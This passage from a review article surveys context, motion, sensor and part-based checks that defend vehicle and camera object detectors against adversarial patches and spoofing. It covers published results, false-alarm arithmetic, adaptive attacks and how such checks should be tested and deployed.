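| Most of the scene, adaptive | Carla, with speeds | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Patch, adaptive, with false speed-sensor data | Carla, with speeds | 90.5% | 85.3% |
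| Patch, adaptive, with false speed-sensor and LiDAR data | Carla, with speeds | 90.9% | 72.7% |

The adaptive attacker reshaped the boxes as well as changing the label. When the attacker could alter most of the scene, about half of all attempts on BDD100K both fooled the detector and escaped PercepGuard. (The paper prints 62.7%, which does not match its own formula.)

Speed helps because a car that stays at a constant distance ahead hardly moves in the image, much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary vehicle. If the camera vehicle is travelling at 40 mph, an object that stays at the same distance ahead can't be a pedestrian. Man and colleagues credit the two speeds with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the lower figure comes from BDD100K and the higher one from Carla, which has fewer classes. They don't report a Carla result under attack without the speeds, so the gain from speed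 alone is uncertain. Detection dropped when the attacker falsified the vehicle's own speed, which is better evidence that PercepGuard relied on it. Falsifying LiDAR data along with the image had little effect, probably because changes in the size of a box already reveal relative speed.

PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of tracked objects on BDD100K and 8% on Carla. If errors are independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of scenes with ten tracked objects. Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision, which they say takes 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered about 0.8 seconds of movement. PercepGuard might need more frames with a faster camera.

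PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks in road tests with a monitor mounted on a truck or a projector in the following vehicle. It missed two attacks in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Man and colleagues also compared PercepGuard with SCEME, which judges each frame separately. On Faster R-CNN, PercepGuard caught 98% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate, a better trade-off than SCEME's. They then trained a version of PercepGuard on SCEME's region features over several frames, and it caught 98% of 200 attacked sequences. When they used SCEME's gates, alone or with the region features, accuracy on clean objects fell below 40%. This fits the earlier evidence that SCEME depends mostly on region features, but accuracy that low may also mean the training failed.

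All the patch attacks turned vehicles into people. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) retested PercepGuard on attacks that also relabelled pedestrians and cyclists. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacks overall and recovered the right class for every attacked vehicle, but it often classified attacked pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. If an attack had relabelled a pedestrian as a car, this error would make PercepGuard's class match the false label. PercepGuard also flagged 23% of correct labels as wrong, compared with 5% in Man and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that attacks changed the boxes as well as the labels, and that missing frames made some cyclists appear to jump forward at the speed of a car.

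Later attacks avoid the conflict between class and motion. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one that shifts the boxes slightly without trying to change the labels. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes attacked this way. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack on cameras that follow a target. A version designed to stay consistent over time triggered PercepGuard 2.8% of the time, less often than ordinary objects do.

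### Surface, depth, shape and parts

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who projects a picture of an object, called a phantom, onto a road or wall, or shows it briefly on a digital billboard. The paper's defence, GhostBusters, gives each detected road sign to four small neural networks.

| Network | What it examines | What the attacker must also control |
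|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign masked out | A place where a sign might stand |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | A smooth surface, without bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The sign's brightness | Realistic brightness in sunlight or headlights |
| Depth | How the picture shifts as the vehicle moves | A shift like that of a real sign |

The context network is most like the checks in earlier sections, but it uses the appearance of the surroundings and needs no other labelled objects. For example, it could learn that signs belong on poles and not in the sky. A final network combines the internal outputs of all four.

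GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm, but the researchers had set the threshold to produce no false alarms, so their absence is not an independent result. The clean images came from night drives through city streets, and the phantoms from only nine surfaces, so performance in daylight or on other surfaces could be worse.

Depth is the most physical of the four cues, because a flat picture of a pedestrian can't shift like a solid body. It is less useful for road signs, which are also flat. GhostBusters also tests only whether a sign is real, not whether its label is right. If the detector labels a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit sign, GhostBusters would be unlikely to flag it, because the sign is real and in a normal place.

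A rule about shape could catch that error. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, which links a sign's label to its shape and markings. One rule requires a stop sign to be octagonal, and another requires an octagonal sign to be a stop sign. If stickers cause the detector to label a stop sign "speed limit sign" but leave its border intact, the label violates the second rule.

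The attacker must therefore disguise the border as well. KEMLP uses a neural network to judge the shape from the border pixels, so a perturbation there might make the octagon look round. The rules also can't reject a complete false stop sign on a billboard, because it has the right shape. Man and colleagues point out that no rule describes a moving vehicle as neatly as "octagon" describes a stop sign.

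In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to moving objects by checking whether an object's parts match its label. A pedestrian relabelled as a "car" would fail because it has arms and legs, so this is one of the most direct tests for that attack. The attacker has to change the apparent parts as well as the label and box. Muller and colleagues report that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on object tracking.

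### Changes between video frames

A perturbation that affects one frame may stand out against the frames around it. AdvIT (Xiao et al., 2019) checks consistency using optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels from one frame to the next. Man and colleagues consider AdvIT limited to small digital perturbations, because some adversarial patches can keep the flow consistent across frames.

*PAT* (2021) checks a suspect frame using the frames immediately before and after it. Its detection network is trained on clean frames and frames with random noise added, so the defender needs no examples of real attacks. But the method looks for one altered frame between two unaltered ones, so it may miss a sticker on a sign, which would be visible in all three frames, or a digital attack that alters all three.

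A sudden change in an object's label can also reveal an attack. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model receives seven frames of driving data. The first three list a stop sign, and the attacker changes it to a speed limit sign from the fourth onward. A real sign would not change this way, so the new label exposes the attack. This check depends on having clean frames first, because the label may never change if stickers fool the detector as soon as the sign comes into view.

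Tracking position over time allows a stricter physical test, because a car can't appear in the middle of the road without having travelled there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this test to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker can spoof LiDAR by creating false returns, so the method compares the objects in the data with those predicted from earlier motion. The prototype had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars, and ran 41 times a second. To evade the check, an attacker must fake the car's approach convincingly as well as its shape.

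An attacker may be able to create believable motion with a fixed pattern that looks different as the viewing angle changes. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), such a pattern on an object makes the detector's 3D boxes shift smoothly from frame to frame, and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The paper lists temporal and physical consistency checks among the possible defences, but describes them as likely to reduce the vulnerability without removing it.

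### Maps and other sensors

Like checks on labels, checks on tracks can't test a hidden object. Man and colleagues suggest comparing the camera with another sensor. If LiDAR measured a solid object where the camera reported empty road, this could indicate a hiding attack. To evade this check, the attacker would have to fool both sensors.

A second sensor is useful only if the system acts when the two sensors disagree. In one of the phantom experiments, a Tesla Model X with radar and ultrasonic sensors slowed from 18 to 14 mph for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. Requiring two sensors to detect an obstacle before braking would stop such attacks, but an attacker could then hide a real pedestrian by fooling either sensor. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle protects the pedestrian but allows more false stops.

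Sensors also disagree without an attack. When Yu and colleagues used a LiDAR detector to supply the 3D boxes for PhySense, accuracy fell to 85.6%. The detector sometimes missed objects even on unaltered data. An attacker may also find one change that affects both sensors. Yu and colleagues cite attacks that alter the shape of a traffic cone, which changes both the camera image and the laser returns.

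Checking detections against a map could flag a stop sign in the middle of a motorway or a car moving along a pavement. Man and colleagues list road layout and speed limits among the information PercepGuard could use, but they tested only the two speeds. A map check would miss false objects in plausible places and might wrongly flag temporary signs. An attacker could defeat it by choosing a plausible location or falsifying the vehicle's position.

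### Does combining checks help?

PhySense estimates a 3D box for each object from the camera image, then combines evidence from the object's size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other road users. For the pedestrian relabelled as a car, the evidence against the label might include a width of 0.5 metres, the texture of cloth, a trajectory typical of walking and a car that gives way.

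The system represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge between objects that interact. It scores each possible set of labels by adding up the support from all the cues, with learned weights for behaviour and interactions, and chooses the set with the highest score. It raises an alarm when a chosen label differs from the detector's. Unlike the edges in a co-occurrence graph, these edges depend on how two objects are moving in the present scene, such as whether they are about to reach the same point.

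Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on videos from the Carla simulator. It detected over 99% of the misclassified objects and supplied the right label for over 98%. It wrongly flagged about 5% of correct labels on nuScenes and Carla and none on KITTI. Most errors involved mixing up cars and trucks, which a vehicle would usually treat alike. The check took 37 milliseconds per input on average.

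Removing any cue and retraining the system made it worse at recovering the right label:

| Cues used | Correct labels recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 98.3% |
| Without interactions | 88.6% |
| Without texture | 87.0% |
| Without behaviour | 83.3% |
| Without size | 70.2% |

The cues therefore don't simply duplicate one another. But the experiment removed each cue, whereas an attacker would supply false evidence, which could do more damage. The behaviour model also uses size, position and speed, and the interaction rules use some of the same measurements. Because only texture depends mainly on other inputs, an attack that shifts the estimated 3D box could distort size, behaviour and interactions together.

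How much a second check helps depends on how often it misses attacks that the first also misses. Suppose each check misses 15% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either check does. If the checks fail independently, both miss only 2.3% of attacks. If the second misses 80% of the attacks that the first misses, both miss 12%, so adding it catches just three more attacks in every hundred. The second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of clean objects, independently of the other, the pair flags nearly 10%.

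GhostBusters gives some evidence that networks using different cues make different errors. At a threshold with no false alarms, its four networks together caught 99.4% of phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the whole task. The four disagreed on 90% of the images. If each gives a yes-or-no answer, at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 22.5%. The combination was much more accurate than that, so the final network must have learned when each one is reliable.

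The researchers also tried eight white-box attacks and found the committee over 50% more accurate on average than its individual members. They argue that if an attacker fools one network, the others will usually expose the attack. An attacker who designs one picture to fool all four networks and the one that combines them is a stronger threat.

Man and colleagues' adaptive attack shows how such a search could work. It minimises a sum of three terms:

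size of the perturbation + 100 × failure to fool the detector + 100 × failure to fool PercepGuard

An attacker could add another term for each additional learned check if they could calculate or approximate how a change to the image affects that check's score. ADC used a similar approach against SCEME, in stages. The extra goals make it harder to fool the detector. With the smallest patches, the share of attacks that fooled the detector fell from 83% to 73% when they also had to fool PercepGuard. With the largest patches, it fell only from 93% to 88%.

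Yu and colleagues also tested PhySense against adaptive attackers, and say it makes attacks harder but is not "bulletproof". One perturbation might satisfy several of its camera-based cues.

Evidence that doesn't come from the image is harder to fake. A patch on the car ahead can change that car's apparent size, texture and path, but not the speed of the vehicle behind it. Man and colleagues note that attacking the wheel-speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle. In the Carla tests, PercepGuard caught 99% of adaptive patch attacks when only the camera was compromised and 73% when the attacker also controlled the speed sensor and LiDAR. Adding another model that reads the same pixels would not force the attacker to compromise another sensor.

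## How should a context check be tested and used?

An operator should treat an alarm from a context check as a reason to look for more evidence, not as proof of an attack. At the false positive rates in the published experiments, a check running on live video would raise hundreds or thousands of false alarms an hour. The alarm also doesn't show which detection is wrong, so a system that deletes suspicious detections could delete correct ones.

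### False alarms per hour

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. The table shows what three false positive rates would mean at that speed.

| False positive rate | Items tested in an hour | False alarms in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per detection | 720,000 (20 per frame) | 720 |
| 0.1% per proposed region | 10.8 million (300 per frame) | 10,800 |
| 10% per image | 36,000 | 3,600 |

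The strictest rate in Li and colleagues' stop sign study was 0.1% per region, and Yin and colleagues tested ADC at 10% per image. Several region alarms would often fall on the same object, so an operator would see fewer than 10,800 separate warnings, but still far too many to investigate.

Nearly all of a context check's attack alarms would be false because attacks are rare. Suppose a vehicle meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, and the attack lasts ten seconds, or 100 frames. A check that flags 80% of attacked frames and 10% of clean ones would raise 80 true alarms and 3.6 million false ones, or one true alarm in about 45,000. Even if the operator counted the whole attack as a single alarm, the check could raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or 36 million frames, for half of its alarms to be real.

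One remedy is to wait until the check has flagged several frames in a row before raising an alarm. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. The table starts from the 10% rate and counts each unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm. The last column has the same number of flagged frames, grouped into five-second runs.

| Flagged frames needed in a row | Alarms an hour, independent errors | Alarms an hour, errors in five-second runs |
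|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,240 | 72 |
| 3 | 32 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 72 |

Requiring a violation to last five frames mainly removes flickering errors, such as a label that the detector gets wrong in a single frame. It would reduce the false alarms to one every three hours if errors were independent, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A boat on a trailer beside a stop sign violates the co-occurrence graph in every frame until the boat or the sign leaves the view, so waiting half a second doesn't prevent that false alarm.

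Waiting also delays the response. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres in half a second. An attacker who knows the rule could show a false object for less than half a second, or make sure at least one frame in every five passes the check.

A test on video should count separate alarms per hour, not flagged frames. If a check raises no false alarms in a test, its actual false alarm rate per hour could still be as high as three divided by the number of hours tested, at 95% confidence. Showing that a check raises at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours would therefore take about 3,000 hours of clean video with no alarms.

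### Which object is wrong?

Since a missing edge counts equally against both labels, a system might respond by discarding the less confident detection. An attacker could then make the system discard a real stop sign by planting a boat that the detector reports with more confidence than the sign. The appearing attack would have the effect of a hiding attack because the defence itself would remove the sign.

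Blaming the label with the most missing edges isn't safe either. Suppose a detector correctly detects a stop sign and a car, and an attacker adds a false boat and a false surfboard. If the graph lacks only the edges from the stop sign to the boat and to the surfboard, the stop sign has two missing edges, the boat and the surfboard have one each, and the car has none. The rule then blames the stop sign, which is real. Any method that relies on the majority has this weakness, because an attacker who can plant several objects can create the majority.

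SCEME can also flag the wrong object, as it did when a misclassified horse led to a false alarm on the person beside it. This happened even at a strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Li and colleagues explain that such errors are rare because the neighbour's own appearance and its other relations usually still fit, but they don't report how often the errors occur, and the attacks were not designed to cause them. An attacker might change the horse to trigger an alarm on the person, so a test should also record how often an attack causes alarms on objects that the attacker left alone.

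### What should the system do after an alarm?

The right response depends on how often false alarms occur and how much harm each would cause.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the image | Storage | The attack still works at the time |
| Lower the object's confidence | A real object may disappear | Plant an object that clashes with a real one |
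| Seek other evidence | Computing time and a short delay | Fool the second source as well |
| Slow down | Unnecessary braking in traffic | Trigger alarms to stop the vehicle |
| Hand over to a person | An interruption, and less trust in later alarms | Flood the person with alarms |

Lowering an object's confidence can remove it from the output, because detectors usually report only objects above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an alarm lowers a stop sign's confidence from 0.8 to 0.4, the detector no longer reports the sign. A safer check would mark the detection as disputed and pass it on with its original confidence.

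At 720 false alarms an hour, a vehicle that braked for each one would brake every five seconds. A security guard who needed 30 seconds to review each alarm could handle 120 an hour, so a single camera would keep six guards busy. Neither automatic braking nor human review is practical until a second test has removed most of the false alarms.

When a context check flags a detection in a moving vehicle, the most useful response is to seek other evidence. The system could compare the detection with radar or LiDAR data, a map, or the object's track over earlier frames. These sources also help show which detection is wrong. If LiDAR finds a flat pole where the camera reports a stop sign and empty road where it reports a boat, the boat is more likely to be the false detection.

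Until that evidence arrives, the vehicle faces the same dilemma as when two sensors disagree. Treating every disputed object as real keeps it from ignoring a real stop sign beside a planted boat, but makes it brake for a false pedestrian.

### A sound test

Someone deciding whether to install a check needs broader evidence than the published tests provide:

| Test | Result to report |
|---|---|
| Clean video from the place of use | Separate false alarms per hour |
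| Real objects in unusual places | Share wrongly flagged |
| Misclassification, hiding and appearing attacks, tested separately | Share of each caught |
| A plain co-occurrence graph on the same images | Share caught at the same false positive rate |
| An attacker who knows the check | Share of attempts that fool both the detector and the check |

Clean video should go through the real detector, so that the detector's ordinary mistakes count as false alarms. Unusual scenes need a separate test because even a long recording may contain few of them.

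*ContextShift* describes a systematic way to produce such scenes. It scores how well each COCO class fits each scene category in Places365, a collection of photographs of places, using a version of pointwise mutual information that runs from −1 to 1. It then changes the background of at most one object per image, or that object's geometric relation to the rest of the scene. A tester could run a context check on objects at each level of compatibility and see where false alarms begin to rise. However, the editing itself might cause some of the alarms.

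Comparing a learned model with plain counts shows whether the model is worth its extra computation. The comparison should include a version of the model without context, as Li and colleagues' experiments did, because the full model may do well by using the attacked object's appearance rather than its context.

The last result in the table, the joint success rate, means little without the false positive rate, because a check that flags every image has a joint success rate of zero but is useless. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, so that readers can compare defences. Even 1% is too high for live video, since at 10 frames a second it would wrongly flag 360 frames an hour.

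### Attackers who know the check

Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images, all designed for image classifiers, and bypassed every one. They tested a white-box attacker, a grey-box attacker, and one who didn't know the detection method existed. Six of the methods were much less effective than their designers had believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against the white-box attacker, who had full knowledge, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

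Carlini and Wagner found that the least effective methods used a second neural network to recognise attacks. They reason that an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool two. SCEME works in roughly this way, and ADC later confirmed that an attacker can fool both the detector and the context check.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. One of the ten methods ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the method still detected 60% of the altered images. They then found that the attack minimised a badly chosen quantity, rewrote the attack, and succeeded 98% of the time.

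By 2020, designers routinely tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defences they studied, although nearly all of them had passed an adaptive test.

Of the 13 defences, the closest to a context check was a consistency test for speech recognition. It transcribed the first half of a recording separately and compared the result with the first half of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, which it appeared to resist. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the sound. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, because they could simply replace the recording. Tramèr and colleagues' own attack produced the chosen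 transcript and passed the consistency test every time. The typical change to the sound was only slightly larger than without the defence (46 steps against 41, on a scale of 65,536).

The same test would work for attacks on context checks. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace a street with a photograph of a lake, which any reasonable context check will accept. If an adaptive attack fails even without a limit, the attack is faulty, and its results at smaller perturbations are not evidence about the defence.

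Another of the 13 defences resembles SCEME more closely in design. It trained one network per class to judge whether an image belonged to that class, then applied the network for the label the classifier predicted. The designers' attack tried to fool whichever wrong-class network was easiest to fool, although the defence used only the network for the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one false label at a time, made the classifier predict it, then fooled that label's network. They repeated this for every false label and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

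ADC targets one false label and its matching auto-encoder, but Yin and colleagues chose that label at random and did not try the others. They also used only ten steps to fool the detector, one to adjust the context profile, and one to adjust the image to match. They chose these numbers by experiment, so more steps may not have helped much. But an attacker who doesn't care which false label the detector reports could try all of them, so ADC's success rates are probably lower than what such an attacker could achieve.

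Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating any published attack as a standard test, since a designer can always build a weak defence that stops that particular attack. A new context check that resists ADC has therefore passed only a preliminary test. The attack should suit the check. For a check that uses only labels, such as SCENE-BERT, the tester could search for the sets of false labels that the check rates as most likely, then attack the detector to produce whichever set is easiest to produce. For a check that uses features, Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple method that defeated many detection schemes, which is to alter the attacked image until its internal features match those of a real example of the false class. Against SCEME, the tester would copy the features of a real car in an ordinary street and would not need to analyse the auto-encoders.

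### Lessons from tests of patch defences

The closest thing to a common test of defences for object detectors is in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers adversarial patches, patterns placed on or near an object. They tested 11 defences with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Their dataset has 94,000 images with 94 types of patch.

According to the benchmark's descriptions, none of the 11 defences checks which objects appear together. Most look for the patch itself, using its texture, its effect on the detector's internal features or its difference from normal images. PAD comes closest to using context, since it looks for regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings. The benchmark centres on pedestrians and covers hiding and appearing attacks. It leaves out misclassification, the attack that co-occurrence checks are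 best suited to catch, so a context check would need additional tests.

Without a defence, the patches in the hiding attacks reduced the detectors' average precision for people to 31 out of 100. The three best defences raised it to about 76. Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences knowing fully how they worked, and concluded that adaptive attacks can "substantially bypass existing defenses". PAD still performed well, which they attribute to its large, complex model making the attacker's calculations difficult. The earlier work by Carlini, Tramèr and their colleagues gives reason for caution, because better-designed attacks have often broken defences that rely only on this difficulty. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image.

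The benchmark includes a test with printed patches, which SCEME was never tested against. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch at different distances, angles and light levels. PAD had been among the best defences on digital images, but many others did better on the photographs because PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them. A context check could similarly do well on digital images but poorly outside the laboratory.

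A defense's accuracy at locating patches was also a poor predictor of how well it stopped attacks. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the fewest successful attacks. Tests of context checks usually measure only whether the check raises an alarm. They should also measure the outcome that matters to the operator, such as whether the vehicle stopped at the sign.

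Context checks may have an advantage over defences that learn from examples of patches, because those defences can fail on new patches. With a defence called SAC, average precision against one unfamiliar patch was 4 before retraining on the larger collection and 71 afterwards, although the new training images did not include that patch either. SCEME and SCENE-BERT learn only from clean images, so they can't overfit to a known set of attacks.

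Researchers now routinely use adaptive tests for patch defences. For example, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) gives the attacker access to the defence in its main experiments. The papers that introduced SCEME and SCENE-BERT did not do this.

### Does anyone use these checks?

There appears to be no public evidence that any deployed driving, surveillance or drone system uses a co-occurrence check. The published experiments use stored images, and none includes a trial in a working product. The US Office of Naval Research and the Army's research laboratory helped to fund SCEME, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded ADC. This funding shows military interest, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted the results. Companies and armed forces have reasons to keep their defences secret, so such a system could exist without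 public documentation.

An operator could first run a context check silently, recording its alarms without letting them affect the system, to measure the false alarm rate at the place of use before anyone relies on the check. A fixed camera would be an easier place to start than a vehicle, because a few months of recordings could cover most of the ordinary scenes it will ever record. Someone would have to review the recordings before using them to update the co-occurrence counts, since an attack among them would cause the check to accept the same false scene later.
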